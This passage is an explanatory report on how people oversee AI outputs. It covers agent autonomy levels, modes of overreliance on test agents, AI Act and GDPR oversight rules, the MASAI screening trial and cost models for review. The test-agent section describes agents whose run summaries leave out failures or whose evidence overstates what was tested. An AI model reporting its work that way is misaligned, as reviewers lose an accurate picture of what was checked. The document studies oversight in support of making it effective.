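Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the agent's user. The closest equivalents among the four roles above are:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request | Author |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Author and approver |
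| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Approver of plans |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or reaches a specified risk | Supervisor |
| 5 | Observer | Watches | Auditor, if the user checks samples |

The word "approver" could seriously mislead a manager, who may assume that this person sees every action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes level 4 as requiring the user to respond only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve, so the approver sees only what the agent brings to them.

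Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and that it doesn't simply follow from the agent's capability. They illustrate this with an agent whose model, tools and task stay the same at every level of autonomy. At level 1, the user plans a research report and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent plans the report and asks the user which topics to explore further. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. For a test pipeline, this suggests that limiting an agent's access can prevent damage without taking any of the reviewer's time. An agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if nobody reads its commands.

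The five levels describe the agent as a whole, so they are less precise than the model from 2000. A test agent might run tests at level 5 but ask an engineer to confirm every expected result, and calling it level 3 on average would describe neither activity. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines another five levels for software work and relates each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an organisation that uses any of these schemes should say which one.

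### Test agents and twelve ways to rely on them too much

An ordinary automated test is a fixed script with inputs and an expected result, and a separate system schedules it. A test agent, as Enoiu defines it, can detect changes in the software, pursue explicit testing goals, create or select tests, work with other agents and produce evidence for software assurance. In earlier work that Enoiu describes, such an agent could be idle, interacting, executing a test, regenerating itself or out of order. Regeneration weakens an engineer's earlier approval of a test, because the engineer has not seen the version that the agent wrote afterwards.

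Enoiu lists twelve modes of overreliance, which occur at five stages of the work.

| Stage | Mode | What the engineer accepts without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Test goal | The agent's choice of what to test |
| Planning | Test strategy | The technique, although another may be necessary |
| Justifying | Claim | The agent's statement of what the test demonstrates |
| Justifying | Reason | A plausible reason for the test |
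| Justifying | Test argument | A coherent rationale with a weak warrant |
| Judging | Oracle | Expected results with little support |
| Judging | Test execution | A summary that may leave out failures or skipped tests |
| Judging | Evidence | Logs or coverage figures that may be irrelevant to the claim |
| Handing over | Delegation | Another agent's work on part of the task |
| Handing over | Escalation | The assumption that the agent will ask for help when necessary |
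| Updating | Regeneration | New tests as equal to or better than the old ones |
| Updating | Maintenance | The assumption that updated tests keep their original purpose |

Enoiu shows how several of these can combine. After a requirement changes in an industrial control system, agent A regenerates the boundary tests and asks agent B to check how the inputs interact. B reports no failures, but its evidence covers only single interaction cases. Agent C flags an important interaction that remains untested, but the summary leaves this out.

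Suppose the system has three fault flags and B switched on one at a time, trying three of the eight possible combinations. "No failures" is a true report of those three, but the engineer takes it to apply to the interactions in general, which is overreliance on evidence and on delegation. The engineer also trusts the summary of the run and assumes that A's new tests serve the same purpose as the old ones. If an old test existed because of an accident years earlier, its replacement might cover the new boundary but omit the case that caused the accident.

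An approver who read every test carefully could still miss the problem, because each existing test may be correct. The error is a missing test, which the catch rate for individual tests doesn't measure. To find the gap, somebody has to compare the tests with a list of the interactions that matter, preferably one that an author wrote beforehand. Alternatively, whenever any agent reports a gap, the pipeline could block the release until a named person has dealt with it. C's warning would then have reached a supervisor directly.

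The list is conceptual and untested. Some modes may be hard to separate. For example, an engineer might accept a wrong expected result because they had already accepted the claim, and a researcher would have to decide which mode to record. Enoiu proposes studies on open-source and industrial software with known, naturally occurring faults. The studies would measure, among other things, how often engineers accept incorrect claims, inspect the evidence, challenge outputs, override the agent and notice lost test goals.

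### Supervision in layers

Some software teams already divide supervision between people and programs. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners about this and surveyed 50 graduates of their institution's computer science programme. They found that the five teams combined three layers, which they call guardrails:

- Preventive guardrails, such as detailed specifications and files of instructions that an AI tool reads before it writes code.
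- Executable guardrails, such as automatic tests and linting, which checks source code against fixed rules.
- Human oversight of what the other two can't settle, especially the software's overall structure and how easily people will be able to maintain it.

An automatic check runs on the code even if the AI ignores its instruction file. One engineer therefore wanted to turn every recurring review comment into a check: "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting." The approver can then focus on decisions that a program can't make.

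Other work moves from the approver to the author. A software architect estimated that reviewing AI-generated code took three to four times as long as generating it, and that two thirds of the time now went into refining the specification. Such practices were not yet common among the 50 survey respondents. Thirteen used instruction files, and 23 reported only informal arrangements for governing AI use, or no monitoring. Eight said responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse.

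Another interviewee described a team that generated code faster than it could supervise it. AI-written changes accumulated for several months without enough review, and by the time the structural problems became visible, the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it. Some such code may run well but be hard to change later because, as one engineer put it, it is "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Stolze and Strässle did not measure how common such code is.

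One interviewee, a senior engineer at a digital agency, no longer tried to understand every line of code and aimed for "operational explainability". This is the study's term for people being able to diagnose a system and reconstruct its behaviour on demand, using logs, diagrams and other summaries. How much a team needs to understand in advance depends on the stakes. The architect said that a short-lived prototype may need no line-by-line understanding, whereas people must know exactly what each statement in a database migration does.

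Operational explainability has an advantage over a written rationale because a log records what the system did, so it is useful even if the model's account of its reasons is unfaithful. A team could also test for operational explainability by picking a past change at random and timing how long somebody takes to reconstruct it. But people reconstruct behaviour only when something prompts them to, such as users complaining that the website logs them out too early. A wrong test that always passes prompts no complaint, so the expected results still need a check before they take effect.

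The study reports what practitioners said but didn't measure whether layered supervision reduces errors. One researcher analysed the interviews, and the engineer who supplied the idea of operational explainability later became the study's second author. Stolze and Strässle disclose this and say the themes were settled before he joined.

### When someone must check a tool's output

In aviation, a tool must be qualified if an organisation intends to rely on its output without full manual verification, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Qualification follows DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, the industry's guidance for airborne software. Tan adds that the required level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the development process and how critical the software is.

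The same program can therefore have a different status in two projects. *ESBMC* (2026) discusses this for the ESBMC program, which searches code for errors. The program is a development aid if engineers check its results independently, but they must qualify it if they rely on those results. Qualification requires a document on the program's intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a procedure for reporting anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version.

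ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, follows a similar principle. It bases the need to qualify a tool on whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and on how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or discover that error. If discovery is very likely, the tool needs no qualification.

An LLM that writes tests would be hard to qualify under such rules, partly because its supplier may update it often. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-330 a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, operating environment and requirements stay the same. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the effects and renew the affected parts of the qualification. It is more practical to treat the LLM as an unqualified aid and check what it produces.

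The safety of that arrangement depends on how reliable the check is. A team can satisfy the rules by having somebody verify the output, even if that reviewer misses half of the wrong assertions. A team that adds a reviewer to avoid qualifying its generator should therefore measure the reviewer's catch rate, or use a qualified program for whatever a program can check.

### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence about dividing work by risk. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

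In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and a radiologist always made the final decision to recall a woman for further examination. The readers knew the system's score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the readers viewed after a first reading without the marks.

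The researchers deliberately used the influence of the score on the readers. They expected radiologists to need less evidence to recall a woman with a high score and more to recall one with a low score. This is sensible if the score is informative, because the best criterion depends on how common cancer is among the scans. In the first analysis, of about 80,000 women, the score concentrated the cancers remarkably well:

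| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Two radiologists read about 7% of the examinations in the AI group, and those examinations contained 85% of the cancers that screening found in the group. But the table can't show how many cancers a single reader missed. The researchers had to follow the women to find out, counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

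*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the follow-up results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
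| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings with AI, and screening found 29% more cancers per woman (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%). The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times that of the group screened without AI (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is below the trial's limit of 1.20, so the new procedure was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but the trial didn't show that it was better. The last two rows correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without. Unlike the advice on used cars, the AI procedure improved detection without causing more false alarms.

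Some of the additional cancers may not have needed treatment. Screening with AI found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 without AI. Low-grade cancers of this kind may never harm the patient, although Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the increase was high-grade. The researchers counted readings but did not measure the time saved. Experienced radiologists did most of the readings, all of which took place at one centre with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Because the AI group had scores, marks and a different number of readers, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

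Programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations in Denmark, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. In Britain, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a trial of nearly 700,000 women that will test whether most images need only one specialist. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

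A software team could copy the Swedish arrangement by assigning two reviewers to the riskiest generated tests and one to the rest. It would first need a risk score that concentrates wrong tests in the high-risk group as effectively as the AI system concentrated cancers. It would also need a way to find the wrong tests its reviewers missed, because interval cancers eventually produce symptoms or appear at a later examination, but a wrong test that never fails may go unnoticed unless an auditor finds it. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't support leaving low-risk tests unread.

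## What the law asks of explanations and of reviewers

An organisation can't always choose where to put its reviewers. For some uses of AI, the law requires that a person be able to overrule the system, or gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation. Suppose a bank buys an AI system that scores loan applicants, and a loan officer sees the score before approving or refusing each loan. In the EU, the AI Act regulates the system and its oversight, while data protection law restricts decisions about individuals made without real human involvement.

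### Four articles of the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the company that develops such a system is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

The provider must supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may affect that accuracy, the oversight measures and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. If the instructions show that the score is less accurate for self-employed applicants, the loan officer can check those applications more closely.

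Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't require an explanation with every output. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The article doesn't mention faithfulness either. A provider could supply SHAP values and correctly describe how it calculates them, and the officer still wouldn't know whether a higher income would have raised the score.

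Article 14 concerns the system's design. The European Commission's text lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

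The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the bank to carry out. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two people each catch half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 75%. They would catch fewer if the same resemblance misled them both.

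The provision on automation bias addresses only awareness, and an officer who is aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system can still miss errors. A warning on the screen might only make the officer reject more scores, both correct and incorrect. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, but it does require that people can "effectively" oversee the system and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks. A regulator could therefore reasonably decide that a warning wasn't enough.

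The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

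An officer with 200 applications a day arguably lacks the necessary support, although the article sets no limit on workload. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often produce an organisational chart and assume it proves compliance. A chart may show that the officer has the authority to refuse a recommendation, but not that the officer has the knowledge or time to do so. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion article about US federal agencies, warns that without these, human involvement may be merely procedural.

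The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the applicant a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The applicant has this right even if the loan officer made the final decision.

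The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, "Your score was too low, and an officer reviewed it" would not be enough. The article doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be, so courts may have to decide.

### Application dates and unfinished standards

The EU had planned to apply the main high-risk rules from August 2026, but postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

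| System | Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The date that counts is when the provider first sold that type and model. A bank could therefore begin using a scoring system in 2029 without these duties if the provider first sold the same model in November 2027 and hadn't significantly changed its design since. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

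Article 86 is in a part of the Act that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it appears to have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a loan applicant can use the right before December 2027.

Standards are meant to turn Article 14's general terms into something a company can check. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published, can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in August 2026, when DIN, the German standards body, opened it for comment until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. A separate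 international document, ISO/IEC 42105, was close to publication in mid-2026, but ISO describes it as guidance.

### Which testing tools are high-risk

Most test generators fall outside the high-risk rules. Classification depends more on a tool's intended purpose than on its technology. A tool can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The uses in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

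| Tool | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes tests for an online shop | No | It has no listed use and no safety function |
| Writes tests for a bank's credit-scoring system | No | It tests a high-risk system but doesn't assess applicants |
| Scores testers on the faults they miss, to help decide promotions | Yes | It evaluates people at work |
| Monitors a medical device during use and warns of dangerous faults | Yes, if the device needs an outside conformity assessment | It is a safety component of a regulated product |

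The Omnibus redefined "safety component" as a component of a product or AI system that is meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The introduction to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union clarifies that safety functions exclude those solely for automation, convenience or the parts of quality control unrelated to safety.

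A tool that generates tests for reactor trip software is harder to classify. Its purpose is arguably to reduce a risk to safety, and a wrong test could let a dangerous fault through. But engineers use it during development, and it doesn't normally become a component of the reactor's protection system. This is a good but not conclusive argument for leaving it outside the high-risk rules. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A company that considers its tool exempt should at least write down why, as the IAPP recommends for AI systems generally.

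The Act leaves most requirements for some products to sector legislation. These products already included cars and aircraft, and the Omnibus added machinery. The tool qualification rules for aviation and road vehicles can therefore matter more to a testing team than Article 14 does.

A tool that isn't high-risk may still affect compliance. If a faulty generated test makes a credit-scoring system look more accurate than it is, the provider may put the wrong figure in the instructions that Article 13 requires. Companies that provide or use any AI system must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

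### Decisions made solely by automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the exception is based on contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

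Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

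The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation because it made no decision, and the lender couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

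Under the judgment, having a person at the end of the process doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one. In Baum and Laux's terms, a loan officer can be a gate, causally necessary to the outcome even though the score has in effect already decided it. But the Court didn't say how strong the score's influence must be. How often officers agree with the score is an unreliable guide on its own, since a careful officer will also follow an accurate score in almost every case. A bank has better evidence of real review if it can show what its officers did when the score was wrong.

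In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company that made the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

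The Court suggested that a company might explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, like the one for the defect predictor. A customer who learns that three years at the same address would have been enough can check whether the company recorded the address correctly. But the company chooses which counterfactual to give, and it could choose the least embarrassing one.

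The words "actually applied" bring the ruling close to requiring faithful explanations. An LLM could use the applicant's file and the final score to write a clear paragraph explaining a refusal. But if the paragraph cites a reason the scoring system never used, it isn't the information the Court described. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

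Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect beside the GDPR. This is plausible for credit scores that decide the outcome, but Article 86 could matter more when a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. The relationship between the two laws may also change. The Omnibus is part of a broader package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and the package also includes proposed changes to the GDPR.

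### Human review in two American rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. They cover significant decisions about such matters as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Companies that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A technology falls under the rules if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the company uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

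- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A loan officer who clicks "approve" without reading the file would fail the second condition. The definition covers what the reviewer knows and does but sets no minimum accuracy, so an officer who reads the file carefully and misses half the errors would still satisfy all three conditions.

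If a decision falls under the rules, the company must notify people before using the technology, generally let them opt out, and explain the technology's logic and the outcome on request. These duties don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. A company may therefore prefer hiring reviewers to explaining its system, and applicants would then depend on a review whose quality they can't see. Article 86 doesn't create this incentive, because its right to an explanation applies even when a human reviewer is involved.

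US medical-device law ties human review to explanation more directly. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

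The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the last condition in guidance that it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and its validation results. It also recommends that the software display the patient information relevant to a recommendation and identify anything missing. For example, a program that recommends a lower dose might show the patient's kidney function and link to the dosing guideline. The clinician could then check the recommendation without knowing exactly how the program computed it, much as a programmer can check a suggested test case by running it.

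The revision also relaxed the third condition. The FDA no longer intends to regulate software merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This may spare clinicians from reading pointless alternatives, but it also gives them less to compare the recommendation with.

The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but not that they do so. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone could open all the documents, but many people who were given an explanation didn't open them all. The tool that checks CT scans for bleeding doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses an image.

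### Testing oversight with planted errors

None of these rules requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, or observe overseers and measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. The first column below adapts three of the paper's checklist items, and the second gives a possible test for each.

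| Checklist item | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Someone has told the officer about automation bias | Does a wrong recommendation cause errors that the officer wouldn't otherwise make? |
| The officer has had training on the system's limits | Can the officer pick out the applications on which the system is likely to fail? |
| The system has a stop button | Does the officer press it when the system malfunctions, and how quickly? |

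An auditor could run such a test at the bank by planting errors. Suppose the auditor mixes 80 invented applications with 320 real ones over several weeks. In 40 of the invented ones, the AI's recommendation is wrong for a reason the officer could find in the file, such as the system counting a repaid debt as outstanding or using the income of another person with the same name. In the other 40, the recommendation is right. Officers know that the bank plants cases but not which ones, and the bank removes the planted cases before they take effect.

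The auditor calculates the catch rate from the 40 wrong recommendations and the false rejection rate from the 40 right ones. To measure automation bias, the auditor asks comparable officers to decide the same faulty applications without a recommendation. If they get 10% wrong and the officers who see the wrong recommendation get 20% wrong, the recommendation has added 10 percentage points to the error rate. The auditor could also show an explanation with a random half of the planted cases to find out whether it helps, but that would need a larger sample.

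Even the basic test may be too small. If officers catch 32 of the 40 errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 90%. A regulator that required at least 70% couldn't be sure that the bank had passed. If they catch 128 of 160 errors, the interval narrows to about 73 to 85%. Planting 160 errors at a rate of one in every ten applications takes 1,600 applications, or about 267 hours of work at ten minutes each. At a more realistic rate of one in a hundred, the auditor would need 16,000 applications. Making errors more frequent would shorten the test but would probably also make officers more alert than usual.

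Langer and colleagues warn that empirical testing takes considerable resources. It requires people experienced in user studies, and a result from one bank may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test when the AI system or the staff change. Reliable conclusions, for example about which explanations help, may require several studies and a systematic analysis of their results.

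Some harms are hard to plant in a test file because people disagree on the right answer. A repaid debt listed as unpaid is a clear error, but fairness has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy them all at once. A score might also underrate applicants from one district by a few points each. Officers couldn't detect this from any single file, so they could pass the test and still approve unfair decisions for years.

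Checklists are cheap, but without concrete standards a company can use them to justify almost any arrangement after the fact. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by requiring a test when the checklist result isn't clear enough. This could work for gaps that a checklist reveals, but a bank with perfect training records and inattentive officers would never have to run the test. It would be safer to choose which systems need a test based on the risk of the decision.

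### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight then legitimises flawed and controversial algorithms, because governments can adopt them on the assumption that a person will prevent harm. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, although they chose the system and set the working conditions.

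Even an unreliable reviewer can remove some of a given system's errors, as the reviewer of the 200 outputs did by lowering the share of wrong ones from 10% to 5.8%. Green's concern is that oversight also changes which systems an agency is willing to use. Suppose an agency would accept an error rate of at most 3% from a system that worked alone, but buys one with a rate of 10% because an official will review its outputs. After review, 5.8% of the approved outputs are wrong, almost twice the rate the agency would have accepted without the official.

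Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but want to make oversight more effective. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. If an official misses errors because of an impossible workload, the agency has failed to provide suitable conditions, but this doesn't prove that oversight is futile. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that overseers are unreliable and proposes institutional safeguards, such as limited terms, collective decisions and opportunities for others to challenge the result.

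The evidence on reviewers partly supports both sides. Programmers missed half of the wrong assertions under fairly good conditions, which fits Green's account. But the Swedish screening trial shows that experienced people with a well-placed AI system can do better than people alone. A person can also do things that have little to do with the catch rate, such as listening to an applicant whose circumstances the form didn't allow for.

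Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show empirically that its proposed form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewer. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system. A test with planted errors could provide the evidence about oversight, but it couldn't settle whether an algorithm should be making recommendations about, for example, who receives welfare benefits. A high catch rate might even make that question easier to avoid.

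## How explanation quality trades off against automation

The law requires human oversight for some AI systems, but for most generated tests the organisation decides whether to have it. It can let outputs take effect automatically, pay people to review them, or pay for review and spend a little more on explanations that may help the reviewers. A simple cost model shows when each choice makes sense.

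### When review and explanations pay

The model uses six quantities. The values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that an output is wrong | Varies |
| L | Harm if a wrong output takes effect | €2,000 |
| c | Catch rate | 0.5 |
| k | Cost of reviewing one output | €10 |
| f | False rejection rate | 0.1 |
| R | Cost of rejecting a right output | €50 |

On average, reviewing an output prevents harm worth p × c × L. It costs the reviewer's time, k, plus the right outputs that the reviewer rejects, (1 − p) × f × R. Review therefore pays if

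p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × R

Solving for p gives the error probability above which review is worthwhile:

p > (k + fR) / (cL + fR) = 15 / 1,005 ≈ 1.5%

If 5% of outputs are wrong, each review prevents €50 of harm and costs €14.75. If 1% are wrong, it prevents €10 and costs €14.95, so the organisation would do better to accept the outputs unread. The result depends heavily on how much harm a wrong output causes. If that harm is only €100, review pays for itself when more than 27% of outputs are wrong, and the threshold falls to 0.015% if the harm is €200,000.

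Now suppose an explanation raises the catch rate by d and adds m to the cost of each review. It pays if

p × d × L > m

If 5% of outputs are wrong, an explanation that costs €3 and adds 0.1 to the catch rate prevents another €10 of harm per output, so it is worth having. If only 1% are wrong, it prevents €2, which is less than it costs. An explanation can also save time, which makes m negative, and it is then worth having even if the catch rate stays the same.

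An explanation that only raises confidence can do more damage than its reading time suggests. In the first example of 200 outputs, explanation A made the reviewer readier to approve, which lowered the catch rate from 50% to 35% and the false rejection rate from 10% to 5%. Explanation B raised the catch rate to 80%. If each adds €3 to a review and 5% of outputs are wrong, the average results per output are:

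| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | €50.00 | €35.00 | €80.00 |
| Reviewer's time | €10.00 | €13.00 | €13.00 |
| Right outputs rejected | €4.75 | €2.38 | €4.75 |
| Net benefit of review | €35.25 | €19.62 | €62.25 |

Even if explanation A cut reviewing time to zero, the net benefit would be about €33, still less than without the explanation. A manager would probably not notice the loss, because approvals would be faster and complaints about rejected work rarer, while the extra errors would surface later or never. If an explanation raises confidence without changing any decision, as poor comments on assertions may do, the direct loss is only the €3. But the loss grows if the team treats a confident approval as a reason to skip another check.

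The organisation can measure k fairly easily but has to estimate p and L, and c tends to fall as errors become rarer. For a reviewer who treats all mistakes as equal, the earlier calculation gave a catch rate of 14% and a false rejection rate of 0.9% when a tenth of outputs are wrong. At those rates, review is worthwhile only when more than 3.7% of outputs are wrong, and at that error level the same reviewer would catch an even smaller share of errors. A team that uses a catch rate from a short test in the formula will therefore overestimate what routine review achieves.

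### Selective review

The error probability usually differs between outputs, so an organisation can use selective review, in which a system gives each output a risk score, accepts those below the threshold and sends the rest to people. The threshold should be based on the costs. With the figures above, even an output with an estimated 2% chance of being wrong should go to a reviewer.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tests, 50 of them wrong. The system scores 800 as safe, with an estimated error rate of 0.5%, and sends the other 200 to a reviewer. The table compares reviewing all 1,000 tests with reviewing only those 200, both when the scores are accurate and when 24 of the 50 wrong tests are among the 800 scored as safe.

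| | Review everything | Selective, accurate scores | Selective, inaccurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reviewed | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong tests that nobody reviews | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Wrong tests that take effect | 25 | 27 | 37 |
| Net benefit of review | €35,250 | €43,230 | €23,130 |

Selective review saves the team four fifths of the reviewing time and lets through only two more wrong tests when the scores are accurate. If the scores are inaccurate, it is much worse than reviewing everything. The true error rate in the safe group is then 3%, six times the estimate and twice the threshold, but the team cannot see this because nobody reads those tests.

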